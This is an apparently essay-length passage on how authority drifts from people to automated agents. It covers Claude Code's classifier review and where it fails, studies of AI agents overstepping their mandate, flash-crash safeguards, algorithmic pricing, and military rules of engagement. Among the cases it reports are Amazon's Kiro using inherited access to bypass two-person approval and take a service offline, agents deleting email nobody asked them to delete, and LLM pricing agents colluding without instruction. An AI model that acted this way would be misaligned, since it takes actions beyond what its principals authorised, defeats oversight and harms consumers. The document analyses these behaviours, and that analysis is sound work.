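In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the method. Claude can read files, and change those inside the project, without review. Riskier steps, such as system commands and web requests, go to an AI classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to influence the decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful steps, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. When the classifier blocks a step, Claude usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve steps by hand again.

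There is fair evidence that automated review prevents harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. In the experiment, the classifier also blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding agents, say their company moved to automated review for the same reason, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

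When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

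Under manual approval, Claude Code asked before modifying files and before running commands. Under automated review, it changes files inside the project without a person or a classifier checking first. Users can inspect and undo these edits later, but the edits determine how a program is built. A hundred of them could tie a project to one company's database without the classifier reviewing any of them.

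The loss is probably small for most users. Someone who approves 97% of requests has little influence on the project through the other 3%, and she may do better to focus on plans, which people do reject. The claim that automated review frees attention for large decisions is reasonable but untested. Comparing how often people reject plans under manual and automated review would be an easy test, but Anthropic's announcement gives only one overall rate.

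### More output than anyone can read

Attention is scarce where people use agents most heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents in interactive sessions ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

The averages hide large differences between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out the study's estimates of how long it would take one person to read a week of agent output:

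| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to more than six million words.

Nobody has to read all of this, just as a manager doesn't read every email her staff send. But an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it, so it matters a great deal who chooses what gets read. Agents are bad at saying what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over a juice box that needs opening as over a bleeding finger. Hochstein notes that staff have tried having another agent triage the requests. This saves time but also gives that agent some control over which decisions a person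 sees.

In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. An agent that waits leaves the decision with the person. But the delay is visible, and a person with a dozen agents waiting has a reason to approve quickly or grant a standing permission. Aghion and Tirole's hurried principal approves for much the same reason.

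Some of the study's findings support the more hopeful view that people move up to larger questions. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and Hochstein reports that Wilmers and colleagues suggest engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation. Hiring managers also now put more weight on judgement. The extra meetings could equally be for coordinating the agents, since employees now spend about 22% of their time managing them, more than double the share a year earlier.

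That last figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Researchers quoted in the article questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, since Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Their doubts apply more to the claims about productivity and hiring than to the reading times, which do little to make the company look good. A firm that builds AI agents is also an extreme case. Still, developers elsewhere describe a similar surge in code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a practitioner study in which one participant's weekly output of code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another described a backlog of changes waiting for review.

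Overload makes it easier for authority to drift, but it doesn't show that any drift has occurred. Evidence of drift would be a course of action that the agents' leanings had determined, and the staffing study did not test for this.

### When an agent exceeds its mandate

An agent's mandate is whatever its principal has authorised it to do, and an agent that goes further has overreached. If the pump maker's assistant signed a ten-year contract with the first foundry, the head of purchasing could compare the contract with his instructions and show that he had overreached. But if he placed 500 defensible orders that left the firm with one supplier, she would find that he had broken no instruction. Tighter permissions would have prevented the contract but not the orders.

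*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. It sorts the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could fall under several. In 261, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

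Two smaller categories seem closer to drift. In 44 incidents, permission granted for one purpose ended up covering others. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild part of the system, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Nobody had decided that an AI agent should be able to make such a change alone, so Kiro did gain authority that nobody had granted. But it gained that authority in one step, through a gap in the permissions that the outage made obvious.

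In another 56 incidents, an agent's behaviour drifted from its role or its user's wishes over repeated interactions. A Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks gradually abandoned its aim of making a profit, letting customers talk it into free goods and prices of zero until the business went broke. Drift of authority is different, because a delegate can keep the same habits, as the pump maker's assistant did, and still end up settling a strategic decision. In the vending business, the customers arguably gained more control than the agent did, and anyone who looked at the prices could have seen the problem.

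Wang and colleagues stress that these counts can't show how common each failure is, because they depend on what people noticed and reported. The databases are especially unlikely to contain drift within a mandate, because a long series of defensible choices leaves nobody with an incident to report. Wang and colleagues also kept only incidents in which an agent had caused an actual failure or harm.

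A test can catch harmless oversteps that never reach a database. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the instruction did not authorise. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there has overreached, even if it then finds the right fix. Four AI models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

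The agents exceeded their mandate in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and set-up. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as they did overall. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to oversteps more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted where the agent would encounter them (17.6%).

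Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. They built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, and a random sample of everyday work would probably give a much lower rate. But they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other ways in which agents overstepped.

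More than a third of the oversteps did no direct harm, and in these cases overreach could turn into drift. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks for advice on which emails to archive or delete and finds that the agent has already archived and deleted some, all of them unimportant. If she lets it pass, the agent may do the same next week, and in practice its mandate now includes deleting her email, although she never decided to extend it.

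Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of task that prompted a question. Relying on them to ask is risky in any case. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same situations in two ways, first as a proposed action to judge and then as a task to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The task version didn't show the proposed action, so a model may sometimes have found a milder one that needed no permission, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

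The limits of a mandate can also be unclear. In Pochampally's study, three people labelled 156 situations and agreed unanimously on what the agent should do in only 79. When the instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, the models became far less willing to act, but most of the people still thought the agent should go ahead in 8 of 12 such cases. The three models Pochampally tested followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so a principal can prevent much overreach by writing down where the mandate ends.

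### An operator who kept the consequential decisions

The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* relied on barriers more than on the agents' judgement. She had no formal training in software and used coding agents to build a healthcare practice a platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She approved or revised the approach before an agent wrote anything. The change then went through project tests and review by a separate agent, and she tried it in a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. File permissions and the system's design enforced her ban on touching production data, so it did not depend on the agents' obedience.

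This worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. For the rest, she depended on reports from other software, and some of those were wrong. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that failed to run were not counted. In the most serious incident, a monitor that could act on its own findings wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a fault and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

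The operator responded by having old failures recreated to see whether her checks would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she explained. In a later comparison with four outside security standards, her existing checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items.

This is a single project, described partly by the person who ran it. It doesn't show whether her method produced safer software than another would have, or whether the agents' leans shaped the platform. She approved each approach, which was a real safeguard, but she was choosing among designs that agents had proposed, in a field where she had little basis for suggesting others. The agents that built, reviewed and audited the software all used Claude models, so the reviewers could have shared the builder's leans. For difficult decisions she also consulted models from Google and OpenAI, which answered without seeing one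 another's replies. That gave her some protection against a shared lean, but only on decisions she had already recognised as difficult.

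## Market data on trading and pricing algorithms

Markets record decisions more exactly than coding sessions do. Futures exchanges log the time, price and accounts of every trade, and German petrol stations must report each price change as they make it. These records show how fast automatic decisions build up and what happens to prices when programs set them. They don't show what the programs' owners knew, which the second half of the working test depends on.

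### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), focuses on one large sale in a market already under strain.

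A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The report doesn't name the group. Many press accounts identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

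The group could have hired a broker to manage the sale, entered the orders by hand, or used a program that took price and time into account. It chose a program whose only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale at least as large, the group had combined manual orders with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

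| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worries about European debt have pushed the Dow Jones index down 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
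| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrink to about $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then recovers. |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling. |

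The rule used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. That often works, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But if fast traders pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they create 10,000 contracts of volume, and the rule sells another 900 although no new investor has bought any. On 6 May the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers were disappearing.

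Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, more than the entire gap between the two groups. But the order's size alone can't explain the crash, because the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts over the next six minutes while prices were rising. The program did damage by selling quickly when few others wanted to buy. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010).

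### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with the account behind each one. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding very little. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based the categories on the three earlier days, so an account's behaviour during the crash couldn't affect its category.

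The high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of all trading on the earlier days, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, or 6,000 together with the market makers. They were not obliged to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes and could not have done so.

High-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. They tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, slightly ahead of slower traders, and the statistical link between their holdings and the price was the same as on the earlier days. That link did change for the market makers. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further, while the market makers kept theirs until after the halt. High-frequency traders therefore did not start the crash, but their usual trading may have briefly deepened it. Kirilenko and colleagues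 avoid a firmer conclusion about cause because prices and holdings affect each other.

These traders behaved the same way on all four days, so monitoring them for changes would have found nothing. Their behaviour was harmless for the first three days but may have made things worse on the fourth, because the market had changed.

For the fund group, the crash was a fault rather than a lasting loss of control. The group had decided to protect its shares, and it did. Its instructions didn't say how low a price to accept, so that was left to the program. A price limit would probably have made the afternoon much calmer. But the E-mini was back near its earlier level by about 3:08, and the group could sell differently next time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency leads a principal to approve without checking. Here, the steepest fall took less time than a principal would have needed to find out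 what was happening.

### Pauses, limits and kill switches

The exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds when a run of automatic sell orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a percent. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the halt with letting traders supply the missing offers to buy. Five seconds was too short for anyone to reconsider a $4 billion sale. People had made the decision to halt trading long before, when they set the threshold.

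Individual shares had no such common safeguard. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening, and on 6 May many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew from the market. Some sell orders then had no real buyers, and some shares traded for as little as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

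Returning decisions to people can cause trouble if everyone does it in the same minute. A pause across the whole market avoids this, because no firm has to keep trading while the others stop to think. The SEC quickly introduced such a pause for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Price bands later replaced it, blocking trades too far from the recent average price and starting a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band.

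Trading pauses have had mixed results since then. According to SEC staff, there were nearly 1,300 on 24 August 2015, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders found it hard to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading, so the pauses may have prolonged the confusion they were meant to end. In March 2020, pauses stopped all US share trading four times, for 15 minutes each. Trading resumed in an orderly way, though prices kept falling for days. Neither episode had a comparable market without pauses against which to measure their effect. The case for pauses rests mainly on events like the E-mini's recovery in 2010, when an interruption was enough to stop a self-reinforcing fall.

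Other controls act before an order reaches the market. In a letter to China's securities regulator, FIA (2015), a trade association for the futures industry, described limits on the size of any one order and on the position a trader can build up in a day. Neither would necessarily have stopped the 2010 sale, because the program placed its orders gradually and the group intended to sell the full amount. These limits work best against plain errors. In August 2012 a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC already required brokers to check orders against limits, and it later found Knight's checks inadequate.

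A kill switch shuts a program down completely, but a person or an automatic trigger has to activate it in time, and it can leave a half-finished position. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reports that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey wants one for AI. If every firm used its kill switch at once, the market could resemble the second half of the 2010 crash, when buyers disappeared because so many systems had stopped together.

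### AI agents that trade

The seller in 2010 used one program in a market full of different ones. AI trading agents could be more alike. In September 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage app, began offering agents to millions of customers, with a choice of models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). With so few underlying models, even a slight shared tendency, such as choosing one option 55% of the time in the earlier example, could affect a very large number of trades.

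Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify market swings by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026). The Bank's November financial stability assessment also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested the idea in a simulated market. They recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled the market with hundreds of agents that decided the same way. In a crash the size of 2010's, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. One false headline also crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the orders arrived almost together. The trading pause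 that US exchanges now use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs.

Two controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that didn't wait for the language model to respond, and a fixed loss limit enforced outside the model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt. The healthcare operator's file permissions worked on the same principle.

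The 400 agents were identical, but real ones may not be, since customers will give them different instructions and different amounts of money. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models in a simulated market repeated the habits of human investors and acted on their expectations more consistently than people do, but also that prompts could change these habits considerably. However, Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and another study in which more capable models acted more alike.

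Someone who gives an agent her savings to trade has knowingly delegated those trades. If thousands of agents then sell together, she may lose money, but she doesn't lose control of the market because she never had it. Drift is more likely within her own account. An agent could make many small, defensible purchases that together leave her dependent on one industry, a level of risk she never chose. The simulations did not test for this, and neither a market-wide trading pause nor a daily loss limit would prevent it.

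### How prices can rise without an agreement

A crash is over in minutes. Pricing programs can change a market for years without anything going visibly wrong.

Suppose two petrol stations sell 1,000 litres an hour between them, and drivers always go to the cheaper one. If both earn a margin of 10 cents a litre, each makes €50 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it sells all 1,000 litres and makes €80 an hour. Once its rival matches the cut, each makes €40 an hour.

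If the rival takes a day to respond, the cut brings in an extra €720, and three days at the lower margin cancel that gain. If the rival responds within five minutes, the extra profit is only €2.50, and 15 minutes at the lower margin cancel it. A program that learns from experience could come to avoid price cuts without any model of why they are unprofitable. If both stations use such programs, both margins can stay high without any agreement.

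Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations in 2020. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation and updates the score after each attempt:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × (profit now + δ × best score available next period)

Here λ sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If δ is zero, the risk of a later price war has no effect on the score. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that when future profits counted, the programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than competing firms would and to punish a rival that cut its price.

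Critics could reasonably say that these early programs learn too slowly for a real market. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer ones can reach high prices within 50,000 periods. That is about six months for a program that changes its price every five minutes, but 137 years for one that changes it daily. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned to punish price cuts so well that neither could gain from making one.

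Prices can also stay high because programs share the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learned in similar ways all underreacted to new information. This kept their profits high even where punishment could not work, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Errors, like leans, are less likely to cancel out when programs share them.

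### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the country's price records to study how it affected competition. Theirs was the first study of such effects in a real market, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how they set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method. For each station, the team looked for a sudden change in four measures: how often it changed prices in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. If at least two of these measures had their sharpest breaks within four weeks of each other, the team counted the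 station as a user. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To allow for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices help stations buy new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

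Comparing local markets is more informative. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing from the software, which suggests that it wasn't simply better at predicting demand. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted the software, and didn't rise otherwise. Stations in those markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase, as we would expect from the example of the two stations.

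An earlier draft, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), shows how much the estimates depend on the method for identifying users. It used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted 30% of stations as users, and found an average increase in margins of 9%. But in markets where both competitors adopted, margins rose by 38%, close to the later figure. That increase was about 3 cents a litre and began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

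One sign of adoption was a faster response to rivals, which is also how the software is supposed to weaken competition. A station that began watching its rivals more closely for another reason could therefore be counted as a user and also earn higher margins. If a head office introduced a new pricing policy along with the software, the software's estimated effect would include the policy's effect. The results for stations without competitors make these explanations less likely but don't exclude them.

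Station owners may have lost some control over strategy, since whether to compete hard on price is a strategic decision and the software seems to have changed it in some markets. Clark and Ershov report that, according to software developers, most users let the programs run without human intervention. An owner who wanted better forecasts and ended up competing less with the station across the road did not knowingly choose that result, although she had asked for more profit and got it.

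An owner's profit from pricing software gives her a reason not to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that she knew how the software made it. Similarly, under the law of agency, a principal who accepts the benefits of an act she never authorised can become bound by it, but generally only if she knows the important facts. An owner who sees a higher margin may attribute it to the software's forecasts. If she learns that the margin comes from matching every cut a rival makes, and leaves the program on, she has chosen that strategy herself. The price records can't show how many owners knew where the margin came from.

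Drivers clearly lost something, but they were not principals. Nobody in a competitive market has the right to set its overall price level, and the public relies on competition to keep prices down. If programs weaken competition, the public loses that protection even though no delegate has taken authority from it.

### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

The programs in the petrol study may have come from different suppliers, but many competing landlords used one supplier, RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. The US Justice Department alleged in a lawsuit that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, that the software used this information to recommend rents to their competitors, and that rents rose as a result.

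RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 and paid no penalty. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that the company accepted three years of monitoring and limits on its use of confidential data. Under the terms listed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, its models may train on confidential lease data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and they may not calculate local effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that the software can accept its own recommendations automatically only if a landlord turns this feature on.

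The age limit on data slows the program's responses. In the petrol example, high margins lasted because each station noticed a price cut within minutes, and a cut that shows up in the data a year later is much harder to punish. But RealPage can still use public information, and a critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could continue mostly as before. MLex reported that the settlement received final approval in May 2026.

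A feature that limits rent cuts biases the product toward higher rents, and automatic acceptance puts its recommendations into effect without anyone reviewing each rent. On those facts alone, a landlord could have lost real authority over her rents. But the Justice Department alleged that landlords had agreed to share their data, which would make the arrangement closer to an open grant of power than to a gradual loss of control that nobody chose. Some landlords may have understood the arrangement, and others may simply have accepted the recommendations. Because RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, no trial established what each party knew.

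### AI agents that set prices

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which AI agents charged more than competing firms would, although nobody had told them to collude. The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written reasoning, and prices rose when the researchers inserted such thoughts. Small changes in the instructions' wording also made a substantial difference to prices.

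Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether this survives when the sellers differ from one another. They gave some agents a long-term goal and others a short-term one, and varied the data, the type of program and the number of sellers:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AI agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted AI agent | 10% |
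| Two AI agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient AI agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient AI agents | 36% |
| Five patient AI agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, which fits the German finding that margins rose only where every competitor adopted algorithmic pricing. A difference in model size didn't lower prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing. Regulators therefore can't assume that every kind of difference between sellers will protect customers.

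Many pricing programs do compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every possible combination, in a market where the cheaper seller wins all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. In one of the exceptions, two copies of the same program kept prices close to the maximum.

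Whether AI agents kept prices high depended on their setup. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. The second setup is also cheaper because it requires fewer calls to a language model, so an engineer could choose it just to save money.

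That engineer's tactical decision would affect whether her firm competes on price. Her manager might approve it to cut computing costs, and neither would have considered its effect on the firm's prices. In a firm that chose the more expensive arrangement, higher profits might look like proof that the software was good. A firm could find out by running both arrangements in similar markets and comparing the prices. If it learns that one keeps prices high and then picks that one for the profit, its owners can no longer say they left the choice to the software.

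## Inquiries into military rules of engagement and AI target selection

An official inquiry can sometimes show what the people in charge knew, which price records can't. Investigators question commanders and crews, and may be able to check their answers against recordings. But most inquiries deal with a single disaster, and the armed service that caused it often does the investigating.

### Who decides when to shoot

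Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. In *Rules of Engagement*, a primer, the Canadian naval officer Phillips (1993) explains that the rules keep forces within the law and government policy but should leave commanders free to decide how to fight. Political leaders decide whether to send forces and for what purpose, and may reserve the authority to use certain weapons or responses. Commanders then adapt the general rules to the mission. US commanders start from the Joint Staff's standing rules and tailor them to the place and the threat, according to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). A crew or soldier makes the final decision, judging whether the aircraft or person ahead has committed a "hostile act" or shows "hostile intent".

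In the 1991 Gulf War, Canadian fighter pilots answered to two authorities. Their government decided how Canada would take part, and American commanders directed their daily missions. This arrangement separates strategic decisions from tactical ones, and it works as long as the tactical decisions don't have strategic consequences. Phillips tells of an Iraqi MiG-25 that flew six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia before the war began. Coalition aircraft had locked on to it and were ready to fire when it turned back. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, reminded his staff that they did not want to start the war over a single aircraft.

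A pilot who fires on his own judgement may commit his country to a conflict. The other side can't easily tell one officer's judgement from a government's order, and it may retaliate before anyone explains. His own government must then defend the shot or disown him. Yet no government can keep every such decision for itself, because a missile can hit a ship before the captain reaches anyone in the capital. Leaders therefore have to decide in advance when officers may fire, much as the Chicago exchange set the threshold for its trading pause long before the 2010 crash.

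A shot still doesn't make war inevitable. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, points out that leaders often try to calm a crisis. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither led to full-scale war at the time. The local decision changed the leaders' options but still left them a choice.

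### Rules that are too loose or too tight

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Rules of Engagement* (1991), his chapter in a book on crisis management, that rules can be too loose or too tight. Rules that are too loose may let a nervous crew start a fight its government wanted to avoid. If the rules are too tight, the crew may take the first hit, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to hold back.

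Phillips illustrates the two errors with two American warships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired on the USS Stark by mistake. The ship did not fire in its own defence, and 37 sailors died. Fourteen months later the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Changing the rules of engagement makes one error less likely and the other more likely. To make both less likely, crews need better information about what is approaching them.

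Governments sometimes accept more danger to their forces for political reasons. During the Falklands War in 1982, the British admiral Sandy Woodward feared that London would again tell him to let the enemy fire first, because Britain wanted the world to see it as the wronged party. American officers have complained about tight rules at least since Vietnam, as a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article describes. In 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth was still talking of "stupid rules of engagement".

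Keeping small decisions at the top is also dangerous. For an air strike in Lebanon in December 1983, the highest levels of the US government chose the targets, weapons and timing. Syrian gunners shot down two of the aircraft. Phillips treats the raid as a warning against leaders who leave a commander no room to decide how to use his forces. Hayes (1989) writes in *Naval Rules of Engagement* that the rules are only a framework and that other factors strongly affect whether a crew fires.

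### Seven minutes in the life of Iran Air 655

After the attack on the USS Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that commanders learned they did not have to be shot at before responding, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews.

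On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. Its airport, Bandar Abbas, served both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The investigators reconstructed those minutes from the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony:

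| Minutes after take-off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ship's radar detects the plane 47 nautical miles away. |
| 3 | An operator receives a brief military identification signal and reports an F-14 fighter. |
| 4 | Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the plane turns away. The superior agrees, but tells him to warn it first. An officer calls out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
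| 5 | The plane reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds fire. |
| 6 | The radar system shows the plane climbing past 11,000 feet. Crew members report that it is descending. Rogers decides to fire. |
| 7 | The missiles hit the plane at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship. |

The signal had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the plane on his screen, but the device that read identification signals stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Once the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, they interpreted other facts to fit that belief. The plane was three or four miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide air corridor. The ship detected no radar signals from it. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles for that reason, but he also knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the silence could also be consistent with an attack.

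The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The plane climbed throughout its flight, and the ship's system tracked the climb correctly. The man who kept reporting a descent had the correct figures on his console, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. The captain's adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted the men reporting to him. The large screens that Rogers used didn't show altitude. He also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects, so he depended heavily on what they told him.

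Extra time before a decision helps only if someone uses it to check the information. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the plane and deciding to fire. He gained over a minute by holding fire at 20 miles, but he was also directing a gun battle with a jammed gun, and the reports he got in that minute were worse than the earlier ones.

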